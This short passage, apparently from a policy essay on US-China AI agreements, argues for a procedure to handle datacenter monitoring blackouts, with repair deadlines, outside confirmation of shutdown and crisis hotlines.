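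These are personal judgments, and a breakdown could take many forms besides a dark datacenter. Even so, they suggest that negotiators should spend at least as much effort on what happens when monitoring fails as on finding secret sites. Friedman would begin with narrower measures, including limited inspections, reversible concessions, outside help with disputes, and crisis hotlines. A blackout procedure would fit well among them. Washington and Beijing could agree on a repair deadline, a way to confirm from outside that a datacenter has shut down, and an official on each side to call. They could send the first notice of a blackout through the AI incident channel they have already announced.
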